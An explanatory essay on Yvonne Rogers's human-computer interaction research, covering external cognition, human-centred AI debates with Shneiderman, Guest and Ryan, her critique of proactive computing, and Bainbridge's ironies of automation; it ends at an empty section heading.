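# Yvonne Rogers on human-centred AI and automation

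## Yvonne Rogers and the ideas she starts from

Yvonne Rogers is a British researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. She is professor of interaction design at University College London (UCL), where she directs the UCL Interaction Centre. Her central theme is augmentation, which means using machines to extend what people can do or think while they still do the task themselves. In recent years she has applied this aim to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing for AI that supports people's thinking instead of taking over their tasks.

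Rogers took her first degree in psychology at the University of Wales, a master's in ergonomics at UCL and a doctorate in Wales on the design of icons for computer screens. She spent the 1990s at Sussex University. She then worked at Indiana University from 2003 and the Open University from 2006, and has been at UCL since September 2011, according to *Yvonne Rogers*, a short biography from the Collège de France. Many students of the field know her through *Interaction Design: Beyond Human-Computer Interaction*, the textbook she wrote with Helen Sharp and Jenny Preece. It is in its sixth edition and has sold over 300,000 copies, according to the speakers' notes for a conference panel in *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?* (Rogers, Churchill and colleagues, 2026).

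SIGCHI, the HCI branch of the computing association ACM, gave Rogers its Lifetime Research Award in 2022 (SIGCHI, 2022). The Royal Society elected her a Fellow that year, and she also received its Milner Award for computer science. The American National Academy of Engineering elected her an international member in 2024 (Cambridge Department of Computer Science and Technology, 2024). The Royal Society's *Professor Yvonne Rogers FRS* lists learning technologies, studies of technology in everyday settings, and a theory called external cognition as the work she is best known for.

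### What HCI studies

According to *Being Human* (Harper, Rodden and colleagues, 2008), a report that Rogers co-edited, HCI began in the late 1970s with usability, meaning how easily people can learn a system and then use it. The first researchers borrowed from human factors engineering, which fits machines to their operators. A typical tool was Fitts's law, a model of human movement from 1954. It predicts how long a user will take to hit a target on a screen, and the time grows as the target gets smaller or farther away. Mobile phone companies used the law to predict how fast people could type on a twelve-key keypad.

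In the 1980s, interest shifted from the user's hand to the user's mind. Researchers at Xerox PARC, a corporate laboratory in California, described the user as an information processor who sees something on the screen, works on it mentally, and responds with a keystroke or mouse movement. Such models had practical uses. In one well-known case, researchers modelled telephone operators at a proposed new workstation and found that the operators would be slower on it than on their existing one.

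Anthropologists and sociologists joined human-computer interaction (HCI) during the 1990s, when networks had made the computer a way to deal with other people, and designers soon followed. HCI today is a mixture of all these disciplines. Rogers, a psychologist by training, made one of her best-known contributions by questioning the information-processor model's assumption that thinking happens almost entirely inside the head.

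### External cognition

In *External cognition* (1996), Mike Scaife and Yvonne Rogers, colleagues at Sussex, started from what developers of graphics tended to assume, which was that colour is better than black and white, animated diagrams are better than still ones, and virtual reality is better than animation. They found a great many experiments on whether pictures helped people, but hardly any account of how pictures helped. Without such an account, a designer cannot tell whether an expensive simulation will do more for a learner than a drawing would.

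They responded by studying the mind and the representations outside it together. They use "external cognition" to mean the relation between a representation in the world (a diagram, a map, a page of notes), the representation in the person's mind, and the processing between them. They describe that relation with three terms.

*Computational offloading* is how much a representation reduces the mental effort of solving a problem, compared with another that carries the same information. Their example is a school geometry problem about two lines that cross a pair of parallels. Readers have to work out which angles and segments lie where if the problem is written in sentences, but can see this in a drawing.

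*Re-representation* means that two forms with the same abstract structure can make a problem easier or harder. Anyone used to decimals can multiply 68 by 10 at once, while LXVIII times X takes real work. (The paper prints LXVII, which is 67. The slip rather helps the argument.)

*Graphical constraining* is the way the elements of a display limit the inferences a person can make from it. For example, a person can draw the premises "all A are B" and "some C are not B" as a circle A inside a circle B, with a mark outside B for a C that is not B. The mark must also fall outside A, so some C are not A. Because nobody can draw an arrangement that the premises forbid, the reasoner never has to consider one.

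Scaife and Rogers treat the three as complementary. The first is a benefit, the second a property of structure, and the third a possible mechanism. In *Diagrammatic Representations in Cognitive Science*, Cheng, Lowe and Scaife later used the same three headings for the benefits of diagrams.

In their 1996 paper, Scaife and Rogers reinterpret evidence from other researchers. In one set of experiments, the psychologists Bauer and Johnson-Laird gave people hard logic problems that require the solver to keep several alternatives in mind. People solved the problems faster and more accurately from diagrams that turned the problem into an electrical circuit or a jigsaw than from sentences, but diagrams with abstract icons did not help. Bauer and Johnson-Laird thought the helpful diagrams let people keep track of the alternatives. Scaife and Rogers think it more likely that the picture and its instructions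 replaced the logic problem with a simpler task and steered people towards one way of solving it. If so, a good diagram may help because it leaves possibilities out.

Two further findings limit what any aid can do. The first is that a diagram's usefulness depends on what the reader already knows. A novice in physics does not draw the inferences that an expert draws from the same figure, and a circuit diagram is meaningless to someone who never learned the symbols. The second is that an aid may help only while it is in use. Students shown a still drawing of a ball rolling out of a curved tube often predict that the ball will keep curving. When Kaiser and colleagues showed students animations of the possible paths, the students invariably chose the correct one, a straight line. But students who saw the animation and then the still drawing did no better on the drawing than students who had seen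 only the drawing. Anyone who claims that a tool augments people therefore has to say whether they measured performance with the tool or afterwards without it.

### One sum, done three ways

Multiplication shows what the terms pick out. Take 68 × 47.

A person multiplying 47 by 68 in their head might work out 7 × 68 = 476, remember it, work out 40 × 68 = 2,720, and add the two to get 3,196. The individual steps are simple. The difficulty is remembering 476 while working out the second product, as well as keeping track of the digits carried within each product.

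On paper, the person writes 476, writes 2,720 beneath it and adds the columns. The page holds the intermediate results, which is offloading. Arabic numerals make the method possible, which is re-representation. The columns keep tens under tens and hundreds under hundreds, which rules out a whole class of mistakes. This is graphical constraining. The person still does every multiplication and every addition. The working stays on the page, so the person or a teacher can find the step that went wrong. Scaife and Rogers call such marks cognitive traces, and they want designers to let people make them.

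A person using a calculator presses the keys and reads 3,196. They still have to know that the situation calls for multiplication, enter the numbers correctly and judge whether the answer is plausible. Since 70 × 50 is 3,500, a display of 31,960 must be wrong, but only someone with a feel for the size of numbers will notice. An ordinary pocket calculator also shows no working to check.

The calculator easily saves the most effort. Designers can use the idea of offloading to judge how much work an aid removes, but not to decide which work the person should keep. In 1996 Scaife and Rogers even concluded that it was best to maximise the load on the external representation. They were discussing students who keep reasoning as they write notes on a problem diagram. If designers apply the same advice to a machine that can do the whole task, the student has nothing left to practise.

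A post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) draws the line differently, suggesting that pen and paper may belong to a special class of aids that improve our thinking in ways that would be impossible without them. On that view, paper does more than save effort. We would then judge a new tool by whether it lets a person think something they couldn't before. A calculator may or may not do this, depending on how its owner uses the time it saves.

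### *Being Human* and the case for values

In 2008 Rogers, Harper and their co-editors recalled that the spread of calculators had made educationalists fear for children's mental arithmetic, and asked which other basic skills might be lost by 2020. They also asked whether "further automation" was the right way for scientists' tools to augment human thinking.

The report came out of a two-day forum near Seville in March 2007. Microsoft Research organised the forum, and Rogers convened it with Richard Harper, Tom Rodden and Abigail Sellen. Microsoft's web page for the project, *Being Human*, gives the report's release date as 2 April 2008. According to *Prepare for hyperconnectivity*, a Science|Business news article, the report represents the conclusions of 45 specialists. The argument is therefore shared, and no single passage can be attributed to Rogers alone.

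The editors argue that HCI had traditionally judged systems by speed, errors and ease of use, which suited office machines. But computers were moving into homes, clothes, buildings and bodies. People were coming to depend on them, stayed connected through them all day, and left lasting records. Efficiency is a poor test of a family photograph album or a device that tracks a child. The editors therefore want designers to ask about human values, by which they mean people's ideas of what is desirable in a given situation, society or culture. Their examples include privacy, health, fair play, rest and being left alone.

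Suppose a company designs a monitor to reassure parents about their diabetic child's blood sugar during the school day. A usability test would show whether the parents can read the display. The editors want to know how the child feels about wearing it in front of the class, what the school nurse and teachers should do with the information, and whether the child should be able to take it off.

To get such questions asked in time, they add a stage called "understand" to the usual cycle of HCI work, in which a team studies users, then designs, builds and evaluates a product. In the new stage, the team decides which values the product should serve and examines the conflicts between them, with help from philosophers and other outsiders. For a device that supports memory, the team would first have to decide what the remembering is for, which might be efficiency at work or telling stories to grandchildren.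 A team that began by building a bigger archive would never find out that people would sometimes be better off forgetting.

The editors also maintain that computer technologies are never neutral and always carry values. One of their own examples fits the opposing view that a tool is only as good or bad as its user. The same software, which lets phones pool what they detect nearby, could help people spot wildlife or help schoolchildren bully a classmate. The diabetes monitor is stronger evidence for the editors' claim. The designer decides whether the child can remove it before anybody uses it, and that choice favours either the parents' peace of mind or the child's independence, whatever the family intends.

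A harder problem is what to do when values conflict. The "understand" stage ends with the project team choosing which values to design for. The editors want users and other stakeholders consulted, but consultation does not settle whose wishes should prevail when the parent and the child disagree, or when the customer and the manufacturer do.

### Risk and regulation

Rogers's published work is about the design and use of technology. The closest it comes to a programme for government is the sixth of the seven recommendations in *Being Human*, a joint text from 2008. Harper and colleagues urged HCI researchers to take an active part in making regulation and policy. They thought the field had confined itself to narrow matters such as the digital divide and computer security, and they wanted it to advise wherever new forms of interaction had serious consequences for society.

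Her more recent remarks on AI concern what people might do with it. In *Yvonne Rogers*, a video interview published by the European platform AIoD on 5 November 2024, she talks about making a difference to society by giving people a way to take more complex decisions. In the text for the 2026 panel, Rogers and colleagues call the future "both exciting but worrying". They write this just after describing participants in online studies who quietly let generative AI, which produces text on request, answer the researchers' questions for them.

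## What human-centred AI means: augmenting people or replacing them

Human-centred AI is the programme of designing AI around people's abilities, needs and control. In the text for their 2026 panel, Rogers and colleagues say its overarching goal is for AI to augment people in their tasks rather than replace them. They name Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, launched in 2019, as one of the first bodies to publish a mission in those terms. Ryan (2025), in *We're only human after all*, counts more than 1,600 academic texts on the approach and 27 universities with laboratories for it, and lists Microsoft, IBM, Google, the G7 and the World Bank among its adopters.

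### Rogers's definition

Rogers took up the subject early, with a single page on "Human-AI", *The New Zeitgeist* (2020), in the proceedings of a Budapest conference on computer-human interaction. *Human-centred AI: the new zeitgeist* (2022), her commentary in the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*, set designers the goal of making AI that would "enhance human capacities and improve their experiences rather than replacing them through automation".

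That wording comes from a quotation in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) by Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Guest quotes three phrases from the commentary and connects them in her own words. In the other two, Rogers writes about reimagining "human-machine interaction in all its guises" and about the "creeping creepiness" of AI.

Rogers was probably replying to another author, perhaps Hancock. His *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021) predicts that machines will become truly independent agents, which hold great promise but may threaten human existence, and suggests how humanity should prepare. *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021) answers him in the same journal, where Carroll's *Should humans look forward to autonomous others?* (2022) appears just before Rogers's commentary in page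 order. If she too was answering Hancock, she changed the question from how people should prepare for machines that act for themselves to what sort of machines designers should make.

Under her definition, designers should improve people's experiences as well as their capacities. A headset that doubled a warehouse worker's speed but made the shift miserable would achieve only one of these aims. In the panel text, Rogers and colleagues add that advocates of human-centred AI thought it paramount for people to stay in control of an AI system, whether it was a thermostat, a self-driving car or an industrial process.

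They also admit that the programme has become harder to follow. Early advocates knew what they had to do until late 2022, when generative AI arrived and began to perform "all manner of knowledge tasks". This upset the definition because designers could no longer assume that the person would write the report and the software would help. The same product can now comment on a draft or write the whole thing, depending on what the user types.

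### Tasks, steps and people

The word "replace" is ambiguous. In the 2022 sentence, "them" could mean human capacities or the people who have them, while in the 2026 text it means people. An accountant who uses a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still prepares the accounts. If the firm buys software that prepares the accounts and asks the accountant to sign them, the software has taken over the task, but the accountant still has a job. If one accountant with that software then does the work of three, two people are out of work, and the firm can still call the software an aid to the one who stayed.

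A claim that a system augments people is incomplete without an account of what those people will still do themselves. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist who helped build the field of HCI, gives an example in his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He thinks conventional AI might lead to home robots that clear an older person's table and load the dishwasher, which he sees as eroding human agency. He would rather build small dishwashers into the table or beside it, so that the person can slide the plates in.

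The dishwasher does the washing in both designs, and Shneiderman doesn't seem to object to that. He wants the person to keep looking after their own table. He is judging which part of the chore matters to them, and his judgement seems right for an older person who can manage the plates. But for someone who can't lift a plate, the robot might restore some independence.

### Shneiderman's two axes

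*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats the level of automation and the level of human control as two separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both. This replaces the common picture of automation as a single line from full human control to full machine control, on which every new automatic function reduces the user's control.

Cameras make the idea concrete, because there is a camera for each corner of the plane:

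| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | A film camera with manual focus and exposure | A modern digital camera |
| **Low human control** | A disposable camera with fixed settings | A roadside speed camera |

The digital camera is one of Shneiderman's examples of AI that leaves people in charge. He points out in an essay that it contains a lot of AI, yet its users can take the picture they want, and more advanced models give them more control. The camera may find a face, focus on it and set the exposure, but the photographer still chooses the subject, the framing and the moment, and can often override the settings. The screen also shows roughly what the picture will look like before the photographer presses the button. This fits his principle, from the same essay, that people must be able to anticipate what automation will do because they are responsible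 for what they do with it.

The framework is useful against engineers who say that users must give up control to get a more capable machine, but less useful for telling whether a person has become more capable. Someone who has relied on automatic exposure for twenty years may get every picture they want without knowing what an aperture is, and the camera still belongs in the top right-hand corner of the framework. Whether this matters depends on whether the owner wanted to learn photography or to record a birthday party.

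In the abstract of her Wheeler Lecture at Cambridge, Rogers calls her vision "more radical" than that of "responsible AI", whose advocates want systems to be reliable, competent and trustworthy. She wants AI "supertools" that expand people's minds as well as making their tasks more efficient. These tools might suggest, prompt, counter-argue, nudge, probe, and even act as a sparring partner or a kind of super-ego. For example, a camera designed this way could prompt a photographer to consider why she always puts people in the middle of the frame, whereas Shneiderman's ideal camera gives her the picture she wants.

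Rogers and Shneiderman both use the word "supertools", but Rogers also describes AI as a sparring partner, a kind of role Shneiderman rejects. He expects future technology to consist of supertools and appliances "rather than teammates, partners, and collaborators". In his view, people already have colleagues to please and inspire, and computers should play a supporting role.

Unlike a tool that acts only when used, a machine that argues with its user takes some control over how the work proceeds, or at least over the user's attention. Unless the user can easily silence it, it would score lower on Shneiderman's scale of human control than a silent machine, even if it improved the user's thinking. Shneiderman also wants to improve people's thinking, with displays that help them ask better questions and make bolder decisions, but the users of those displays ask the questions themselves.

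Shneiderman asks for more accountability than Rogers does. He wants engineering teams to build reliable systems, managers to run a safety culture, and industry bodies to certify the results. His essay proposes putting the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Rogers's definition covers what happens between a user and a system, but it gives little guidance on who should answer for the damage when the system fails.

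### Guest's objection: all AI involves human thought

Guest compares Rogers's definition with several others. Researchers at IBM describe AI that amplifies human abilities rather than displacing them and keeps people in control. A European Union document emphasises fundamental rights and human dignity. Guest finds four themes mixed together in this literature: supporting human skills, building in values such as transparency, using human performance as a benchmark, and studying AI systems with the methods of psychology.

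Rogers's definition fits the theme of supporting human skills. The benchmark theme is almost the opposite, since a machine that matches people at their own tasks is an obvious candidate to take over those tasks. Two laboratories could therefore both call their work human-centred while having opposite aims.

Guest's main objection is that calling some AI human-centred suggests that other AI is not, and she argues that no such AI can exist. She defines AI as a relationship between people and a technology in which the technology appears to do some of their cognitive labour. Without a calculator, somebody would have to do the sum, which is cognitive labour, so the relationship between people and calculators counts as AI. An abacus and an alarm clock count as well. Few engineers would use the word so broadly, but her argument depends only on AI being a relationship. Since one side of that relationship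 is always human, there is no AI without human thought in it.

She adds that the human side includes many people the user never meets, such as the programmers who write the code and the badly paid workers who refine the output of chatbots. She illustrates this with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that toured from the late 18th century with a person hidden in its cabinet.

Guest widens the term AI and then divides it into three relations, which can overlap. The table lists the typical features of each, with her example from arithmetic.

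| Relation in Guest's terms | Value | Effect on the person's skill | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Beneficial | The person gains a skill | An abacus, compared with mental arithmetic |
| Replacement | Neutral | The skill stays as it was | A calculator, compared with an adult who can already do arithmetic |
| Displacement | Harmful | The person loses the skill or never forms it | An electronic computer, compared with a human computer |

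Guest uses "replacement" more narrowly than usual, to mean that a machine takes over some mental work and leaves the person's ability unchanged. An abacus does not take over the work, because someone who knows how to use it must move the beads, and learning to do so benefits mental arithmetic. The human computers in the last row were people, often women, who calculated for a living. Katherine Johnson, who worked out trajectories at NASA, recalled that when the agency turned to electronic computers, it had her check the machine's answer, which she found to be correct. Guest counts the whole relationship as displacement because machines took over from people like Johnson and helped to erase them from the historical record.

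Guest's labels depend on whose loss she counts, which is a weakness in her scheme. She compares the alarm clock with the knocker-upper, a person whom workers relied on to wake them. Mary Smith did this for the dockers of Limehouse in 1931 with a peashooter. Guest calls the alarm clock a neutral replacement, although she says that it automated Smith's profession completely. That is fair from the docker's side, since he still gets up for work, but Smith might have disagreed. The human computers' work was also automated, and Guest calls that replacement "harmful".

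Rogers can accept most of Guest's argument and still use the term "human-centred". Even if no AI exists without people, the term can name an aim that designers pursue well or badly. Similarly, it makes sense to complain that a hospital is run around its doctors' timetable, even though every hospital has patients. Guest also separates good relations from bad ones, and her distinction between enhancement and displacement is close to Rogers's.

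A tool could improve its user's thinking while depending on hidden workers elsewhere who label data for very little pay. Under Rogers's definition, as Guest quotes it, that tool would still count as human-centred. *Being Human* does advise designers to consult stakeholders other than the user, but they would have to interpret that advice very broadly to include a subcontractor's staff on another continent.

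### One calculator, two users

Guest's best example is a child with a calculator. The child can read numbers, knows what the plus sign means and can press the keys, but has not yet learned to add. Using the calculator, the child gets right answers but skips the practice that would teach addition. Guest calls this displacement, and it is why schools keep calculators away from children who have not learned basic numeracy.

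Guest notes that the child's ignorance shows when a number is too big for the machine. For example, an eight-digit calculator can't display either number in the sum 250,400,000 + 375,800,000. An adult who understands addition can split the sum, using the calculator to find that 400,000 + 800,000 = 1,200,000. The adult then carries the one million and adds 250 + 375 + 1 to get 626 million, which makes the total 626,200,000. The child doesn't understand addition well enough to do this with the same calculator.

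Guest classifies an adult's use of a calculator in two ways. When she introduces her definitions, she calls the relationship "likely enhancement", because adults keep the skills they have and do their sums faster. Her table lists it as replacement, with a neutral value and no effect on cognition. In her later discussion, she follows the table and calls the relationship "overall neutral", on the grounds that the calculator offers no new skills.

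The two verdicts depend on whether speed alone counts as a benefit. The calculator doesn't enhance its user if enhancement requires a new skill, but it does if doing the same thing faster is enough, as would almost every machine people choose to buy. Guest also concedes in a footnote that skills like long division may waste away, adding that "we tolerate this". That loss would be a small displacement. One adult's use of a calculator could therefore arguably fit all three labels, depending on the skill and the period considered.

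Rogers's definition doesn't settle this either. The calculator enhances the adult's capacity to complete a tax return while replacing their capacity to multiply.

The two calculators in the example are identical, so the device cannot be the reason one user is better off and the other worse off. Whether a device augments someone also depends on what that person already knows and what they are trying to learn to do. A designer therefore cannot tell whether a product augments people by looking at the product alone.

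Whether a tool augments people depends on who uses it, and Rogers can accommodate this more easily than most advocates of human-centred AI. In their work on external cognition, she and Scaife had already argued that a diagram's value depends on its reader. She could likewise specify the user in her claim and say that a calculator augments adults who can add. Designers can also build for learners, for example by making a calculator that asks for an estimate before it shows the answer. But design alone cannot ensure augmentation when a company sells one product to everyone. Schools deal with calculators by making rules about who may use them and when, and such rules have to come from teachers or parents.

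Guest judges current AI much more harshly. She argues that large language models displace essay writing, image generators displace artists, and chatbots displace human companionship. If that holds for every use of these systems, Rogers's plan for AI that argues and probes has little future, since such AI would most likely be built on a language model.

Guest's own method gives a reason to doubt such a general result, because she insists on judging a person's relationship to a technology rather than the technology in the abstract. A student who has a model write an essay has a different relationship to the model than a student who writes the essay and asks the model to criticise its weakest paragraph. Guest's verdict fits the first student well. To apply it to the second, she would have to show that the student's skill suffers even though the student does the writing.

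Some of Guest's complaints still apply to the second student's use of AI. The model depends on the same hidden labour, and its criticisms may be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Guest also warns that machines designed to pass for people can psychologically damage some users. That concern, which Shneiderman shares, applies directly to a "sparring partner". Rogers could address it by building a critic that never pretends to be a person, though the word "super-ego" works against this.

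### Ryan's objection to the phrase

Ryan criticises the term "human-centred" itself. He examines 20 texts that promote the approach, using *The Order of Things*, in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that the idea of "the human" as something that both studies and is studied is fairly recent and may not last.

Ryan's simplest complaint is that supporters of human-centred AI define it against "machine-centred" AI, but he can find nobody who claims that label, and people build AI for people anyway. He is also amused that Shneiderman calls for "a second Copernican Revolution" to put humans at the centre of design, since the first moved them away from the centre.

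The joke is fair, but the complaint is weaker than it looks. A team can care about nurses and still build a ward system without watching any of them work. Rogers and colleagues say that the call for human-centred AI was meant to widen an agenda that was "largely technical in its aspirations". That describes what researchers attend to and does not accuse them of being against humanity. Rogers can point to a practical difference between studying the ward and studying only a benchmark.

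Ryan then asks how anyone can rank values as more or less human. He argues that this requires a fixed account of human nature, but ideas of human nature have changed throughout history. People who were sure of theirs have often treated others as less than human. He thinks augmentation makes this problem worse, because many of the 20 texts look forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence, and people who decline to merge might then be valued less.

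Rogers can test whether a diagram helps people follow an argument by comparing how particular people do with and without it, and she needs no theory of human nature to do so. She does need a view about which abilities are worth keeping, which no experiment can give her. Someone with a calculator can give up long division, for example, but perhaps should keep a feel for the size of numbers. Ryan's worry about those who decline also applies to ordinary work, without any merger. If most of an office works faster with AI, a colleague who prefers to think unaided will start to look slow, even if the tool was meant to be voluntary.

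Ryan also finds a contradiction in the demand for more human control, because supporters blame AI's bias on human data, designers and users, and then prescribe more human involvement. This argument bears more on Shneiderman than on Rogers, and it overlooks that people can correct other people's mistakes, as editors do for writers. Ryan is more persuasive when he says that the trouble often starts earlier, with the decision to sort people into categories at all. An overseer who only checks each classification for errors won't question that decision.

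His remaining substantive criticism is that a programme centred on humans neglects everything else, and he mentions climate change and the loss of species. Shneiderman at least partly answers this by including environmental protection among the considerations his approach encourages. Rogers's definition doesn't include it, so a system that helps a trawler captain overfish could still count as augmenting people.

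Others would keep the phrase but broaden its view of the human. *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI* (2024) draws on another French philosopher, Jean-François Lyotard, to argue that this view should include vulnerability and novelty. It links these to social recognition and to epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their standing as knowers. A definition based on capacities can easily miss vulnerability. A frail patient, for example, may want a system to respect her privacy more than she wants it to extend what she can do. Rogers's second clause, about improving people's experiences, leaves room for that, but it gives designers no guidance on what to do when the two aims conflict.

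Ryan's most damaging point is that human-centred AI is a form of "human-washing", because a firm can endorse it at almost no cost and nobody makes the firm show how it complies. Rogers's sentence, as written, is open to this criticism, since a company that dismisses half its support staff and gives the rest a chatbot can truthfully say that it augments its employees. To rule that out, she would have to ask how many people still do the work and what they can do with and without the system. Experiments are needed to find out how often people do better with AI than without it.

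## Who takes the initiative: the case against systems that act for people

Rogers argued against machines that take over people's tasks long before generative AI arrived. In 2006 she criticised calm computing, a vision of computers that serve people from the background without demanding attention. She objected most to proactive systems, which act or speak without being asked, based on an estimate of what the user needs.

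### Calm computing

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, expected people to live among computers hidden in walls, chairs, clothes and light switches. *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996), which he wrote with his colleague John Seely Brown, describes how many people once shared a single mainframe, and then each person had their own computer. In the coming era of "ubiquitous computing", many computers would share each person. Hundreds of computers could not each take up a person's whole attention as one can, so they would have to stay out of the way for people to remain "serene and in control".

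Weiser and Brown define calm in terms of attention. The centre is what a person is attending to, and the periphery is what they are attuned to without focusing on it. A driver doesn't listen to the engine but notices at once if it makes an odd noise. Calm technology moves easily between the two. One of their examples is the artist Natalie Jeremijenko's Dangling String, an eight-foot length of plastic that hangs from a small motor in a corridor ceiling. A cable connects the motor to the office network, and every bit of data that passes makes the motor twitch. The string whirls noisily when the network is busy and barely moves when it is quiet, so people in nearby offices can follow the traffic without looking at a screen.

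The string does not infer anything about people or do their work for them. Weiser and Brown also insist that the individual, not the environment, should decide what moves to the centre of attention. This is why they like windows between offices and hallways. Someone on the phone can see a colleague peer in for the third time and choose whether to respond, whereas in an open-plan office the colleague would be standing at the desk.

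In Weiser's earlier scenario, from 1991, machines take more of the initiative. The alarm clock of Sal, an executive and single mother, detects that she is about to wake and asks if she wants coffee, and her windows display traces of her neighbours' comings and goings. Other researchers went further with "proactive computing", programming computers to act on people's behalf. Rogers treats all this as one tradition. That is reasonable as a history of the field, but a little unfair to the 1996 essay, which argues for quiet machines and hardly mentions machines that make decisions.

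### Rogers's argument

Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, compares Sal's life with that of the Victorian aristocracy, whose servants were supposed to be invisible to them. Her case against building such a world has four steps:

1. To act for people, a system has to infer what they want, feel or intend.
2. These inferences often fail, because people's habits and motives vary so much.
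3. Even if they succeeded, people might become worse at learning, remembering and thinking for themselves.
4. Designers should therefore help people to be more active, instead of making their surroundings act for them.

Rogers writes most about failed inference. IBM's BlueEyes project aimed to build computers that could "see" and "feel" as people do, and its website listed among its achievements a television that turned itself on when someone in the room made eye contact with it. Rogers imagines a reader who looks up from a book, stares into space for a moment and finds the television on. People misread each other too, she says, but a machine would probably do it far more often, and we would be slower to forgive it.

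She also cites field studies of how people manage their lives, from a man with early Alzheimer's disease to high-powered professionals. The researchers found daily life more fluid and idiosyncratic than theories of "context" had assumed. Rogers concluded that systems that sense a person's context and use it to guide them would probably only ever succeed in highly constrained settings.

In her 2006 paper, Rogers asks whether it is desirable to depend on computers for everyday decisions, whether our abilities will suffer if we do, and how designers should choose which activities to leave to people. She leaves these questions open and cites no study that answers them, so the paper does not show that proactive systems make people passive.

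### Proactive people

Rogers wanted the field to move from proactive computing to "proactive people". She thought technology could sometimes be exciting or even provocative, and make people think about what they were doing. She preferred small sets of devices to computing spread through the whole environment. Each set would be for a particular place and purpose, and teachers, doctors or scientists could set it up themselves. She picked out three promising areas: play and learning, science, and persuasion.

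As an example from learning, she describes Ambient Wood, her own project with colleagues, in which children explored a real wood using handmade devices that let them hear the sounds of biological processes and watch clips of life cycles. The children's movements triggered some of the sounds and clips, and they had to collect others themselves. In RoomQuake, designers simulated earthquakes in a classroom, and pupils took readings and modelled the events with string and styrofoam balls.

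Scientists would get better ways to explore the data streaming from sensors in the environment. Rogers accepts that software should do much of the data management, as long as scientists can examine the data and draw their own inferences. Her examples of persuasion include a phone app that groups of teenage girls used to compare their step counts, and a device at the sink that chimed when somebody turned off the tap.

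Rogers raises some of the objections herself. Children can play imaginatively with a cardboard box, which costs nothing, while many of the pioneering projects needed a lot of equipment and a team of researchers. People who try to give up a habit often relapse, and nobody had yet run long-term studies of whether constant feedback prevents this. She reports that evaluations of the learning projects were positive, but a child's excitement in a wood with many researchers present is weak evidence of how the projects would work on an ordinary school day.

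Persuasion also complicates her position. She suggests that a device might help people with gentle "nagging" when they are at their weakest. Such a device would be proactive, since it would have to estimate when its owner was about to give in and then speak first. Rogers distinguishes it from the systems she criticises because its users own the data and act for themselves. She therefore objects more to machines that act in a person's place than to machines that start a conversation.

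### What better machines change

Mistaking a daydreamer for a television viewer is an engineering failure, and engineers have since become much better at solving such problems. An AI model can now process somebody's diary, inbox and spoken request together. Rogers's expectation that systems that act for people would work only in highly constrained settings looks weaker than it did in 2006.

A system can detect what is happening to someone without detecting what they want. A person who hasn't decided whether to go to a party has no settled wish to detect, and may form one only by thinking about who will be there. Rogers didn't make this point in 2006, but it supports her conclusion better than the BlueEyes television does, because better sensors or models wouldn't remove the problem.

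Timing interruptions well may also be harder than it looks. In *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) drew on research into how people interrupt one another and compared two prototypes. One adapted its spoken interruptions to their urgency and to the difficulty of the user's task, and the other did not. People did not judge the adaptive version to be better timed, but the study tested only one adaptive prototype, and a better one might succeed.

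Accurate inference has a price as well. Rogers describes a care home where researchers gave residents and staff badges to wear, put switches on the doors and installed load sensors in the beds. They wanted to track the residents' weight, but the same sensors could show how badly someone slept, or that a second person had got into the bed. An assistant that knows its user better usually has to observe more of the user's life, so this problem grows as the technology improves. (Rogers herself thought that arguments about privacy had overwhelmed the field and left too little room for other human concerns.)

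Even where inference fails, it doesn't follow that people should do more for themselves. Rogers mentions, without complaint, supermarket doors that open as customers approach and taps that run when someone puts a hand under them. These devices act unprompted but have almost nothing to infer, and few people mind not opening the door themselves. A designer who accepted everything she says about inference could build more devices like these. Her conclusion also needs the claim about lost abilities, and the best support for that claim came from an older study of factories and aircraft.

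### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at UCL, where Rogers now works. Her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* examined industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator stands by in case something goes wrong. Designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to include emergencies.

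An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with very few actions, while a novice overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Because manual skills fade without use, an expert who has spent a long time watching the computer may be no better than a novice when an alarm sounds and they have to take over. The plant is probably behaving strangely at that point, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average.

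Knowledge of the plant also declines, since people build it up by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

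Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Managers may make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

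Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. This part of the case against automation therefore gets stronger as systems become more reliable, even though progress has weakened Rogers's point about inference.

Bainbridge reports evidence that automation can make people think more as well as less. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots who used an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, apparently because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. They planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, and Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. A machine that takes over one task can therefore make people more engaged in another. Weiser and Brown hoped for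 something similar when they wrote about computers leaving people more time to be fully human.

Rogers's argument concerns people who must supervise a machine or take over from it, so it doesn't apply to every automatic device. Shoppers, for example, don't need to stay in practice in case a supermarket's automatic door fails. Where someone else will always deal with the breakdown, Rogers has to rely instead on a judgement about which abilities are worth keeping, and some, such as remembering to buy milk, may not be.

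### Technology that nobody remarks on

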